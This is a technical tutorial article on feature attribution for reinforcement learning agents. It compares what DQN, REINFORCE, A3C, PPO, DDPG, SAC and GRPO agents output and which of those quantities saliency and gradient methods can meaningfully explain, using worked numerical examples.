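# Feature attribution across value-based, policy-gradient and actor-critic reinforcement learning

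## What do the three families of agents learn, and what does attribution ask of them?

Feature attribution methods explain a trained model by scoring how much each part of its input contributes to a chosen output. For example, they can show which pixels of a photograph raised the score for "dog". In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions, and a person can learn almost nothing from the network's weights about why the agent turned left rather than right. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers on explaining such agents or making them transparent. Some of those papers reuse methods that researchers first built to explain classifiers.

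An image classifier has one obvious output to explain, the score of its predicted class, but an agent may have several, and its training algorithm determines which ones. Researchers usually sort these algorithms into three families. Value-based methods learn how good each action is, policy-gradient methods learn directly how often to take each action, and actor-critic methods learn both a policy and an estimate of value.

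### States, returns and values

The standard description of an agent's problem is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state given only the current state and action. At each time step, the agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Saulières writes a state as a set of features, which attribution methods score. Often the agent has only partial information about the state, called an observation.

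Suppose a delivery robot stands at a junction. It has three sensor readings: its battery charge, whether the door at the end of the right-hand corridor is open, and whether the light in that corridor is on. If the robot turns left, it delivers a small parcel at once for a reward of 6. If it turns right and the door is open, it earns nothing on the first step, then delivers a large parcel on the second for a reward of 10. If it turns right and the door is closed, it earns nothing. The task ends after either route. The door is currently open and the light is on.

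The return is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow a time step, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, turning left has a return of 6 and turning right has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Suppose the robot's current policy turns left with probability 0.25 and right with probability 0.75. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards, so Q is 6 for left and 9 for right. The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s under the policy, here 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 9 = 8.25. The advantage, Q(s,a) minus V(s), is −2.25 for left and +0.75 for right. It measures how much better an action is than the policy's average, so the advantages, weighted by the policy's probabilities, sum to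 zero. V changes with the policy, and would be 9 at the same junction if the robot always turned right.

### Value-based agents

A value-based agent learns Q and gets its policy for free, by taking the action with the highest value. The classic algorithm is Q-learning, which rests on a consistency condition known as the Bellman equation: under the best policy, the value of an action equals the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best action in the next state. After each step, the algorithm moves its estimate a little towards that sum:

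Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there, and α is the learning rate. The bracket is the temporal-difference error, the gap between two estimates made one step apart. Suppose the robot's estimates are 5 for turning right and 8 for the best action in the corridor. It turns right, receives no reward, and computes a target of 0 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. The error is 2.2, and with α = 0.1 the estimate rises from 5 to 5.22. Over many visits the corridor estimate rises towards 10, which raises the junction estimate towards 9.

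A table of separate estimates is impractical when the state is a video screen. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore estimated Q with a convolutional neural network, which they called a deep Q-network (DQN). They trained it by gradient descent on the squared temporal-difference error, computing the target with fixed weights from the previous iteration. They sampled the training data at random from a memory of past steps, because consecutive frames are too similar to train on well. To keep exploring, the agent took a random action with a probability that fell from 1 to 0.1 during the first million frames.

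DQN takes only the state as input and has one output unit per action, so a single pass gives the whole vector of Q values. Some earlier networks also took the action as an input and needed a separate pass for each action. The games Mnih and colleagues tried had between 4 and 18 actions. The input was a stack of the last four frames at 84 by 84 pixels, so attribution can assign a score to each of 28,224 numbers for each output. During training, every positive reward counted as 1 and every negative reward as −1. An attribution for a Q value therefore explains a forecast of discounted, clipped rewards, not the expected game score.

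### Policy-gradient agents

A policy-gradient agent skips the value estimates and adjusts the policy itself. With discrete actions, the network ends in one logit per action, an unnormalised score, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, is the oldest algorithm of this kind. The agent acts, waits to see the return R, and then changes the network's weights θ in the direction

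∇ log π(a|s; θ) × R

where π(a|s; θ) is the probability that the policy gave to the action taken and ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. In words, the update makes the action more probable in proportion to the return that followed it.

Under a softmax policy, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the logit for "right" is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 when the robot has turned right, and −0.75 when it has turned left. A right turn changes that logit by 0.25 × 9 = 2.25, and a left turn changes it by −0.75 × 6 = −4.5. The average change is 0.56, which is in the correct direction, but individual updates vary widely. Because every reward here is positive, the robot reinforces even its poorer choice whenever it makes it.

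The remedy is to subtract from R what reinforcement learning texts call a baseline, a value that depends on the state but not on the action. With V = 8.25 as the baseline, the two pushes become +0.19 and +1.69. Both now point in the right direction, and their average is unchanged at 0.56. In attribution research, "baseline" instead means the reference input or replacement value that represents a feature's absence.

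### Actor-critic agents

In practice V is unknown, so a network estimates it. Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016) point out in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a policy-gradient method with a learned V can be viewed as an actor-critic method, with the policy as the actor and the value estimate as the critic. Their algorithm, asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), runs many copies of the agent in parallel. It estimates each action's advantage by adding the discounted rewards of the next few steps to the discounted V of the state reached, then subtracting the V of the starting state. The network typically has a softmax output for the policy and a linear output for V, which share all the other layers.

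Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, keeps this scheme but limits how far one batch of data can move the policy. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) multiply the advantage estimate by the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, and clip the ratio to a band such as 0.8 to 1.2. With that band, once an action with a positive advantage has become 20 per cent more probable, raising its probability further does not increase the objective.

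PPO is both a policy gradient method and an actor-critic method. Schulman and colleagues present it as a family of policy gradient methods, but the heading of their pseudocode reads "PPO, Actor-Critic Style". Recent papers also differ in which label they use. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) lists PPO among policy gradient methods, while *CDE* (2025) introduces it as "a canonical actor–critic method". "Policy gradient" describes how the policy changes, by following the gradient of its log-probabilities weighted by an advantage, and "actor-critic" means that the advantage comes from a learned value function. The actor-critic label is more useful for attribution because it indicates that there is a value output to explain.

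Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) and SAC arrive at the actor-critic design from Q-learning, to handle continuous actions such as the torque on a robot's joint. Picking the action with the highest Q value is easy with 18 discrete actions but slow when the action is a real number, because every step then needs its own optimization. Dividing the range into discrete settings does not help much. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) calculate in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* that an arm with seven joints and three settings per joint already has 3⁷ = 2,187 actions. Their algorithm, DDPG, trains an actor that maps the state straight to one action, and a critic Q(s,a) that takes the state and the action as inputs. The critic learns from temporal-difference errors, much as DQN does. The gradient of the critic's Q with respect to the action shows how to change the action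 to increase Q, and the chain rule converts this into an update to the actor's weights.

Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, note that DDPG can be seen as both an actor-critic algorithm and approximate Q-learning. They also found it brittle. Their soft actor-critic (SAC) instead uses a stochastic policy, commonly a Gaussian whose mean and covariance come from a network. Its objective adds a bonus to each reward, equal to the policy's entropy (a measure of its randomness) times a weight called the temperature. The critic's "soft" Q value therefore estimates future reward plus future entropy bonuses, and it equals the ordinary action value only in the limit where the temperature goes to zero.

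### What a trained agent exposes

The table lists the numbers available from each kind of agent after training, if the developer kept all of the agent's networks.

| Algorithm | Outputs of the trained networks | What selects the action |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | A vector of Q values, one per action | The highest Q value |
| REINFORCE | Logits, or the probabilities that softmax makes of them | A draw from the probabilities |
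| A3C, and PPO with discrete actions | Logits or probabilities, plus V(s) | A draw from the probabilities |
| PPO with continuous actions | A mean action and a spread, plus V(s) | A draw from the Gaussian |
| DDPG | One action, plus Q(s,a) | The actor's output |
| SAC | A mean action and a spread, plus a soft Q(s,a) | A draw from the Gaussian |

Value outputs differ across these agents, even when they share the same notation. DQN outputs the values of all actions at once. The DDPG and SAC critics take a state and an action as input and output a single value, so an attribution can score the parts of the action as well as the parts of the observation. The only value an A3C or PPO agent outputs is V, the value of the state, so it gives no value for an action it did not take. The advantages used to train it were estimated from the rewards of particular episodes.

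After training, an actor-critic agent does not use its critic to choose actions. In DDPG, the actor alone computes the action, and the critic is used only in the learning updates. *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations* (2026) likewise describes the actor as selecting the control action and the critic as evaluating how good it is. A developer can therefore delete the critic after training without changing the agent's behaviour. DQN, by contrast, needs its value network to choose actions. The value estimate of a published actor-critic agent can be explained only if the developer saved the critic.

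Some current policy-gradient methods never train a critic. The best-known is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which developers use on language models. There, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the choice of the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the policy is the language model itself. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) lists DeepSeek-R1 among the models trained with GRPO and reports that the critic in standard PPO is often as large as the policy. GRPO saves the memory a critic would use by sampling several answers to the same prompt and comparing their rewards. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of four are correct and get a reward of 1 while the others get 0, the correct answers have an advantage of +1 and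 the wrong ones −1. According to *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026), GRPO and PPO differ only in how they construct the advantage.

Outside language tasks, dropping the critic can lower performance. *Learning Without Critics?*, by de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues (2025), compared PPO with GRPO and other critic-free variants on five classical control tasks, with ten random seeds each and a million steps of training. PPO, which learns a critic, was clearly ahead on every task except CartPole, a short pole-balancing problem, where the critic-free variants often did better. They caution that they had not tuned PPO much and that it may look worse on CartPole than it should. Critics are therefore unlikely to disappear from robotics and control. A language model trained with GRPO, like a REINFORCE agent, has logits and probabilities to attribute but no V.

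### Attribution as three choices

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) considers a model f that turns an input with d features into a single number, and defines an attribution as a list of d scores that divides the credit for that number among the features. Applying this general definition to an agent requires choosing the features, the quantity to attribute, and what counts as removing a feature.

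The features can be the raw inputs or groups of them. For the robot, they are three sensor readings. For an Atari agent, they may be single pixels, patches of the screen, or whole objects such as the ball and the paddle. The analyst must also decide whether a pixel in the newest frame and the same pixel three frames earlier are one feature or two. An attribution over an image, drawn as a heat map, is called a saliency map.

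Feature attribution measures how a single number, the attributed quantity, depends on the features. This number is easy to choose for a classifier, and Sarpong and Commey use the logit of the target class. For an agent, it could be any quantity in the table above or a combination, such as the difference between two Q values. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes gradient-based saliency methods that differentiate the policy and others that differentiate the value function. The resulting maps may disagree, because a full battery might raise the value of both corridors equally without changing the choice between them.

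How to remove an input is the least obvious choice, because a neural network cannot run with an input missing and needs a replacement value. Suppose the robot's network has learned the right values and outputs Q(right) = 9 when the door sensor reads "open" and 0 when it reads "closed", whatever the light sensor reads. We can replace the "open" reading with a fixed baseline, "closed". The output then drops from 9 to 0, so the door sensor scores 9. We can also draw replacement readings from the training data and average the outputs. If the door was open in half of those data, the average output is 4.5, so the score is also 4.5. A third method uses only replacements that fit the other readings. If the corridor light is on, and has only ever been on when the door was open, every replacement is "open", so the output stays at 9 and the score is 0.

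So the same sensor can receive an attribution of 9, 4.5 or 0, even when the network and the attributed quantity stay the same. Using a plain gradient is also a choice, because it removes nothing and measures only the effect of a tiny change. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they trace much of the disagreement between methods to assumptions that users rarely see. They cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The comparison used predictive models rather than agents, but adding a policy or a critic does not reduce the ambiguity.

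Sarpong and Commey use "value function" for the rule that assigns a number to each set of features that are present, which is unrelated to V or Q. Game theorists call that rule a characteristic function, a safer name when discussing Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over all such sets.

If a method removes a sensor's reading by substituting a fixed baseline or a value drawn independently of the other sensors, a sensor that the robot's network ignores scores zero, however much it matters to the delivery. If the replacement must fit the other readings, an ignored sensor can get a nonzero score when the method averages over sets of features, as Shapley values do. Suppose the network uses only the light sensor. When the light reading is missing, learning that the door is open makes it more likely that the light is on, which changes the expected output, so the door sensor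 can receive some of the credit. It gets this credit because the two readings are correlated in the data, even though the network doesn't use the door sensor. Faithfulness is the degree to which an attribution reflects what the network actually computes.

### Attribution is not credit assignment

Feature attribution differs from temporal credit assignment, an older problem in reinforcement learning with a similar name. Temporal credit assignment is part of learning, and means working out which past action earned a reward. This is hard because the reward may come late. In Atari games, Mnih and colleagues note, feedback on an action can arrive thousands of time steps afterwards. When the robot receives its 10 for the large parcel, credit assignment traces the reward back to the right turn at the junction. Feature attribution divides a number computed at the junction, such as Q(right), among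 the parts of that one observation, which are the battery, the door and the light. It is usually computed after the learning is done.

A critic helps with credit assignment because V differs at each step and so shows where an episode improved or worsened. GRPO has no critic and applies one advantage to every token of an answer, which, according to *A Brief Overview* (2026), makes it extremely difficult to credit specific tokens. A GRPO-trained model can still have well-defined feature attributions, since its logits depend on its input like those of any other network.

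Some explanation methods fall between the two problems. Cheng and colleagues classify them separately as state-level methods because they score time steps rather than features. One of them, StateMask, trains a second network that makes the agent act at random at certain steps while changing the final reward as little as possible. Steps where acting at random has little effect on the reward are considered unimportant.

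When a language model generates a token, that token becomes part of its next input, so it is both a past action and a present feature. The token's attribution score measures how strongly the next token's logit depends on it, and a token can score high without having contributed to the reward.

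## Which output should be attributed?

The best output to attribute depends on what the analyst wants to explain. An analyst can attribute a value, such as V or the Q value of the chosen action, to explain why the agent's estimated return is high. Explaining why the agent turned right rather than left requires a number that compares the two actions. Researchers have often attributed values when they wanted to explain choices, but a feature can have a high attribution for a value and zero attribution for the choice between actions.

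### What each family supplies

There are eight common candidates, though no family of algorithms provides all of them. Four concern expected return: the chosen action's Q value, the gap between that Q value and the highest among the other actions, the advantage, and V. The other four describe the policy: an action's logit, its probability, its log-probability, and the policy's entropy.

| Attributed quantity | DQN | REINFORCE, GRPO | A3C, PPO with discrete actions | DDPG, SAC |
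|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q of the chosen action | Direct | Needs a new Q network | Needs a new Q network | Direct (a soft Q in SAC) |
| Gap to the best alternative | By subtraction | Needs a new Q network | Needs a new Q network | Only against alternatives the analyst picks |
| Advantage | Q minus V, for a stated policy | Needs a new Q network | Needs a new Q network | Q minus an estimate of V |
| Logit, probability, log-probability | Only after adding a softmax | Direct | Direct | A log-density in SAC, nothing in DDPG |
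| Policy entropy | Only after adding a softmax | Direct | Direct | From the Gaussian in SAC, nothing in DDPG |
| V | The highest Q | Needs a new V network | Direct | Q at the actor's action in DDPG, an average over sampled actions in SAC |

To get V for a policy with no critic, a developer can freeze the policy, run many episodes, record the return that followed each state, and train a network to predict those returns. A Q network also needs the action as an input, and its training data must include actions that the policy rarely takes. Either way, the attribution explains the new network, which played no part in the agent's decisions.

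For A3C and PPO, an analyst with a simulator can estimate Q by trying an action, observing the reward r and next state s′, and computing r + γV(s′). This estimate can't be used for attribution because it isn't a function of the current observation. If the analyst blanks out a pixel in the current frame, the simulator still returns the same reward and next state, so every feature would score zero.

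In a DQN, the advantage depends on which policy is used to define V. If the agent always takes the action with the highest Q, then V equals that Q and the chosen action's advantage is always zero. If V is instead the average of the Q values, as it would be for an agent that picked actions at random, that action's advantage is usually positive. An analyst who reports an advantage for a DQN therefore has to state which policy it refers to.

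### Why a measure of choice should ignore shifts

By the definition of the advantage, Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a). The V term is the same for every action, so it has no effect on which action comes out on top. More generally, we can add any number c to all the Q values in a state and the greedy action stays the same:

argmax [Q(s,a) + c] = argmax Q(s,a)

The number c can differ from state to state. A softmax policy has the same property with respect to its logits z, because the factor exp(c) appears in both the numerator and the denominator:

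exp(z_a + c) / Σ exp(z_b + c) = exp(c) exp(z_a) / [exp(c) Σ exp(z_b)] = exp(z_a) / Σ exp(z_b)

If removing a feature shifts every Q value or every logit by the same amount, the agent acts exactly as before, so a score meant to explain its choice should be zero. The score is zero if the attributed output is the gap between two actions' Q values or logits, the advantage, the probability, the log-probability or the entropy, but not if it is a single Q value, a single logit or V.

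Q and V fail the test, but attributing them can still explain the return the agent predicts. If all the Q values fall by 4, the predicted return is 4 lower. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, point out that a DQN's outputs mix the value of the state with the value of each action. They propose using the advantage to measure the value of actions and the Q value to measure the value of the state. In their tests, different saliency methods did best on each measure.

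The forecast may also be inaccurate. According to *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (Schulman, Chen and Abbeel, 2017), Q-learning can work well even though its estimated Q values are very inaccurate. An agent only needs to rank its actions correctly to act well, so good performance is not evidence that the size of its Q values is meaningful.

A single logit is harder to defend, because its level can change without changing the policy. Suppose two delivery robots have the same policy, which depends only on the door sensor, but the second robot's network also adds the battery charge, a number between 0 and 1, to both of its logits. If we replace a battery reading of 0.8 with 0, the logit for "right" falls by 0.8 in the second robot and doesn't change in the first. An attribution of that logit would credit the battery with influencing whether the second robot turns right,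 even though the battery has no effect on its behavior.

### A worked example

Suppose a DQN chooses between left, right and stay, and we remove one feature at a time.

| Input | Q(left) | Q(right) | Q(stay) | Drop in Q(right) | Drop in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 10.0 | 10.5 | 9.0 | | |
| Without A | 6.0 | 6.5 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Without B | 10.4 | 10.1 | 9.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
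| Without C | 9.0 | 10.5 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 |

With all features present, the agent goes right, and the gap between Q(right) and the best alternative is 10.5 − 10.0 = 0.5. Only removing B changes the choice. The gap falls to −0.3, so the agent goes left. Yet attributing Q(right) makes A ten times as important as B, because removing A greatly lowers the reward the agent expects, even though it still goes right. Attributing V also ranks A above B. For a greedy agent, V is the highest Q, which drops by 4.0 without A and by only 0.1 without B.

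The gap also has a natural threshold. The agent switches to another action when the drop exceeds the original gap, here 0.5.

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma et al., 2019) describes a chess position in which both misleading patterns occur. The chess program Stockfish, playing white, moves a bishop to b6, where it traps black's rook and queen. White's queen is like feature A. It plays no part in the tactic, but removing it makes white's prospects much worse whatever move white plays, so methods that measure the drop in Q or V mark it as important. A black pawn on c6 is more like feature C. Removing it makes a different bishop move more attractive but doesn't change the value of the chosen move, so a method that measures changes across the whole policy marks the pawn as important.

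Whether C should score zero depends on which actions the question compares. Removing C increases right's lead over left from 0.5 to 1.5 and reduces its lead over stay from 1.5 to 0.5. C therefore contributes −1.0 to the lead over left and +1.0 to the lead over stay. The gap to the best alternative shows neither effect, because the runner-up changes from left to stay while the gap remains 0.5. If someone asks "why right and not stay?", the analyst should fix that pair of actions and attribute the difference between their Q values.

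In *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) make the related criticism that attributing only the chosen action's output doesn't explain why the agent preferred that action to the others. Attributing the pairwise difference between the chosen action's output and each rejected action's output addresses this, but it takes one attribution per rejected action, or 17 maps per decision in an Atari game with 18 actions.

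Like the gap, the advantage ignores A and C, but its score for B depends on the policy used to define V. For a greedy policy, right's advantage falls from 0 to −0.3. For a policy that picks actions at random, it falls from 0.67 to 0.27, a drop of 0.4. The greedy version also gives no credit to a feature whose removal shrinks right's lead but leaves it the best action. For example, if removing a feature cut the lead from 0.5 to 0.1, right's advantage would still be 0.

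### Turning Q values into probabilities

A DQN has no action probabilities, so comparing it with a policy-gradient agent requires some kind of bridge. The usual one is to apply a softmax to the Q values:

P(s,a) = exp(Q(s,a)) / Σ exp(Q(s,b))

Puri and colleagues use this formula to measure what they call the relative expected reward of an action. Chen and colleagues let the analyst attribute the Q value either before or after the softmax, as researchers do with classifiers. In our example, A is the most important feature before the softmax, but after it A scores zero and only B affects the probability of going right, which drops from 0.55 to 0.37 (a drop of 0.17 before rounding).

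The softmax removes the problem with shifts but introduces one with scale. Suppose we multiply all rewards by 10. Every return becomes ten times larger, so accurate Q values do too, but the greedy policy stays the same. The Q values are now (100, 105, 90) with all features and (104, 101, 90) without B. Removing B therefore lowers the probability of going right from 0.993 to 0.047, which gives B a score of 0.95 instead of the 0.17 it had before the rewards were scaled.

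Scale can reverse the ranking of the features as well as stretch their scores, so an analyst can't always trust the ranking either. For example, suppose removing a fourth feature, D, gives Q values of (10.45, 10.5, 10.45). The agent still goes right, but by a margin of only 0.05 over each alternative. The table compares D with B.

| Measure | B | D |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in the gap | 0.8 | 0.45 |
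| Drop in P(right), original rewards | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Drop in P(right), rewards × 10 | 0.95 | 0.54 |

With the original rewards, the softmax ranks feature D above feature B, even though only B changes the action. With the larger rewards, it ranks B first by a wide margin. The larger rewards multiply the drop in the gap by 10 for both features, so ranking features by that drop gives the same order in both cases.

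The scale of rewards is largely conventional. Mnih and colleagues clipped their Atari rewards, while Huber and colleagues scaled theirs so that the smallest possible reward was 1. Huber and colleagues' Pac-Man agent had Q values of around 1 in some states and around 50 in others. If the differences between actions' Q values vary similarly, the same softmax could assign nearly equal probabilities to all actions in one state and nearly all the probability to one action in another, so attribution scores from the two states would not be comparable.

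An analyst can adjust for scale by dividing the Q values by a temperature α before applying the softmax. Multiplying both the rewards and the temperature by 10 leaves the probabilities unchanged. The formula above implicitly sets α = 1. A DQN never draws actions from these probabilities, so no value of α is correct for it, and the temperature is only part of the explanation.

Entropy depends on temperature in the same way, and it is a weak measure of choice because it does not show which action the agent favours. With α = 1, removing B raises the entropy only from 0.95 to 0.97, although the agent's preferred action changes from right to left. Removing C does not change the entropy, because left and stay swap probabilities. Entropy measures how undecided a policy is, so it is useful for finding the features that make an agent more or less certain.

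### When the bridge is exact

There is one setting in which a softmax over Q values is the agent's real policy and the temperature is part of its objective. This is maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the framework behind SAC and its entropy bonus. An action's soft Q value counts the bonuses of all later steps but not the current one. In a given state, the best policy π is therefore the one that maximises

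Σ π(a|s) [Q(s,a) − α log π(a|s)]

where the second term is the entropy bonus for the current step. Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by comparing π with a particular target policy. First, define the soft state value as

V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/α)

and the target policy as π*(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/α). Its probabilities sum to one because V is exactly the constant needed to normalise them. Rearranging gives Q(s,a) = V(s) + α log π*(a|s). If we substitute this into the objective, it becomes

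V(s) − α Σ π(a|s) log [π(a|s)/π*(a|s)]

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π and π*, a measure of how much two distributions differ. It is never negative and equals zero only when they are the same, so the best policy is π*, and its value is V(s). Taking logarithms then gives the identity

log π(a|s) = (Q(s,a) − V(s))/α

The log-probability of an action is its soft advantage divided by the temperature α. As α approaches zero, V approaches the highest Q value and the policy becomes greedy.

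We can check this on the example by setting α = 1 and treating the numbers as soft Q values. With all features, V is 11.10, which is above the highest Q because V includes the entropy bonus. The log-probability of going right is therefore 10.5 − 11.10 = −0.60. Without A, Q(right) and V both drop by 4.0, so the log-probability doesn't change. Without B, Q(right) drops by 0.40 and V by 0.02, so the log-probability drops by 0.38. For such an agent, attributing the log-probability is the same as attributing the advantage, apart from the factor α. If we multiply the rewards by 10 and leave α alone, the agent does become more decisive, so the larger change in probability correctly describes its behaviour.

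The identity lets us recover only the differences between Q values from the policy: Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = α [log π(a|s) − log π(b|s)]. As Schulman, Chen and Abbeel put it, a policy-gradient method with this objective finds the optimal Q function up to an additive constant. The drop of 4.0 caused by removing A lies entirely in that constant, so no analysis of the policy's outputs alone can detect it.

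How closely a real agent satisfies the identity depends on its design. In one version of their algorithm, Unified Path Consistency Learning, Nachum and colleagues used a single Q network and computed both the policy and V from its outputs with the formulas above. The identity therefore holds for any input, including one with features removed, even if the Q values are wrong.

SAC trains its actor and critic as separate networks, so how well the identity holds depends on how closely training has brought them into agreement. Each round of training moves the policy towards one proportional to exp(Q/α). Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Max-Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching and A Case Study on LQR* that the guarantee of reaching the optimal policy assumes every step is carried out without error. In practice, many algorithms restrict the policy to a simple family such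 as Gaussians, which have a single peak. If a car can avoid an obstacle equally well by steering left or right, the critic can give both options a high Q value, but a Gaussian actor cannot put a peak on each. Removing features may also produce an observation unlike anything in the training data, and training has not forced the two networks to agree on such observations. An analyst should therefore not assume that a SAC actor's log-density can stand in for its critic.

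### Why ordinary policy-gradient logits are not values

There are two reasons not to treat the logits of a REINFORCE or PPO agent as rough Q values, although both are lists of scores with one entry per action. The first is that training doesn't fix the overall level of the logits. When the delivery robot turns right, the gradient is +0.25 for the "right" logit and −0.25 for the "left" logit. These gradients sum to zero for any number of actions, so they don't push the logits up or down as a group. The logits' common level depends on how the network was initialised and on the side effects of changing weights that the logits share.

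The other reason is that without an entropy bonus, the differences between logits don't settle at the differences in value either. The robot's Q values at the junction stay at 6 and 9, a difference of 3, whatever its policy there. When the probability of turning right is 0.75, the logits differ by log 3, or 1.10. Turning right is the better action, so the average update keeps widening that difference, which reaches 4.60 at a probability of 0.99 and 6.91 at 0.999. Nachum and colleagues note that the optimal policy for the ordinary objective gives the best action a probability of 1, which a softmax can only approach as the difference between the logits grows without limit. The size of that difference therefore depends partly on how long the agent trained.

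If the return included an entropy bonus with α = 1, and the robot had no further choices in the corridor, the difference between the logits would instead settle at 3. The robot would then turn right about 95 per cent of the time.

Developers often add some entropy regularisation to ordinary policy-gradient training to encourage exploration, which brings the two cases closer together. *Combining policy gradient and Q-learning* (2016) connects the point where this training converges to the Q values of the resulting policy. When the regularisation is small, the Q values implied by the policy come close to satisfying the Bellman equation. However, Schulman, Chen and Abbeel observe that this analysis covers only the tabular case, in which every state has its own separate entries. The analysis also describes the end of training, and a deployed network may have stopped training well before that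 point.

The outputs of a policy-gradient agent are a sound basis for explaining its behaviour, as long as they are not read as forecasts of reward. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) explain behaviour by attributing action probabilities. They warn that attributions of a value function explain a prediction, and that reading them as explanations of behaviour risks misunderstanding the agent. For continuous actions, where the probability of any exact action is generally zero, they attribute the mean action instead.

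With discrete actions, the analyst can attribute either an action's probability or the difference between two actions' logits, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose an agent has two actions and removing a feature reduces the logit difference by 2. If the agent's action had a probability of 0.5 before the removal, it falls to 0.12. If it had a probability of 0.999, it falls only to 0.993. Attributing the probability shows how much a feature changes how often the agent would take the action, which a safety engineer may care about. Attributing the logit difference also detects features that push strongly towards an action the agent is already almost certain to take.

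## How do gradient and relevance-propagation methods work on these agents?

Gradient methods score a feature by how quickly the attributed quantity changes when the feature changes slightly. Relevance propagation divides the attributed quantity among the features by passing it back through the network layer by layer. Both need access to the network's weights, but they take little compute because a single backward pass can score every feature.

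### The plain gradient

A gradient saliency map holds the network's weights fixed and differentiates an output f with respect to the input x, whereas training differentiates a loss with respect to the weights. Feature i gets the score ∂f/∂xᵢ. In a DQN, f is usually the Q value of one action or the difference between two Q values. In a softmax policy it is a logit, a probability or a log-probability, and in a critic it is V(s) or Q(s,a). The gradients of all the outputs form the Jacobian, a matrix with one row per output and one column per input number. For an Atari DQN with 18 actions, the Jacobian has 18 rows and 28,224 columns, and computing each row takes one backward pass.

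The gradient of Q(right) − Q(left) is the gradient of Q(right) minus the gradient of Q(left). After 18 backward passes, one for each action, the analyst can map the difference between any two actions by subtraction. The analyst has to subtract before taking absolute values. Suppose brightening a pixel raises Q(right) at a rate of 2 and lowers Q(left) at the same rate. The gap changes at a rate of 4, but the two absolute values are equal, so subtracting them gives zero.

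Many published maps show only absolute values. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) explain in *SmoothGrad* that the sign of a gradient depends on context. A classifier's gradient may be positive on a white ball against a dark background and negative on a dark ball against a bright one. They found absolute values clearer for varied photographs, but the sign was informative for handwritten digits, which are always white. Objects in an Atari game mostly keep their colours too, so the sign may be worth showing there.

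*Robust Dual View Deep Agent* (2018) uses absolute Jacobians to produce saliency maps for both the policy and value outputs of agents that shoot a monster or gather medical kits. On visual inspection, both sets of maps highlighted reasonable regions, such as the area around the monster, but this does not show that the agent would act differently if those regions changed.

The plain gradient's main weakness is that it measures only the effect of a tiny change in a feature. Suppose the delivery robot's door sensor now reports how far the door is open, from 0 to 1, and the robot fits through once the door is half open. Its network outputs Q(right) = 18d for an opening d below 0.5, and 9 for any larger opening. With the door fully open, the gradient is zero, although closing the door would lower Q(right) from 9 to 0. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017)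 gives a similar example and treats it as a basic failure, arguing that a feature should not score zero if changing it alone from its baseline changes the output.

### Two maps from one dueling network

Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made an early use of Jacobian maps on agents. Their dueling network is a DQN whose upper layers split into two streams. One stream outputs a single number V, the other outputs a number A for each action, and the network combines them as

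Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a) − (average of A over all actions)

If we average both sides over the actions, the A terms cancel, so V here is the average of the Q values rather than the highest one. Wang and colleagues also tried subtracting the highest A, which would make V the greedy value, but they preferred the average because it made training more stable.

"Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning" computed the absolute gradient of the state value V, and separately that of the advantage A for the action with the highest advantage, in the car-racing game Enduro. The V map highlighted the road, especially the horizon where new cars appear, and the score display. The advantage map was almost blank when no car was near, and lit up when a car was immediately in front. This fits the distinction between explaining a forecast and explaining a choice, because a car on the horizon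 affects the expected return whatever the agent does now, while a car just ahead affects which way it should steer. The published maps cover only two moments of play, so they don't show how often this pattern holds.

A gradient map of an ordinary Q value adds the gradients of the state value and the advantage together, and the state value may dominate the result. Wang and colleagues report that for an agent trained on the submarine game Seaquest without separating the two, the best and second-best Q values differed by about 0.04 on average, while the average state value was about 15. These figures describe outputs rather than gradients, but they suggest that only a small part of a Q value depends on the choice of action.

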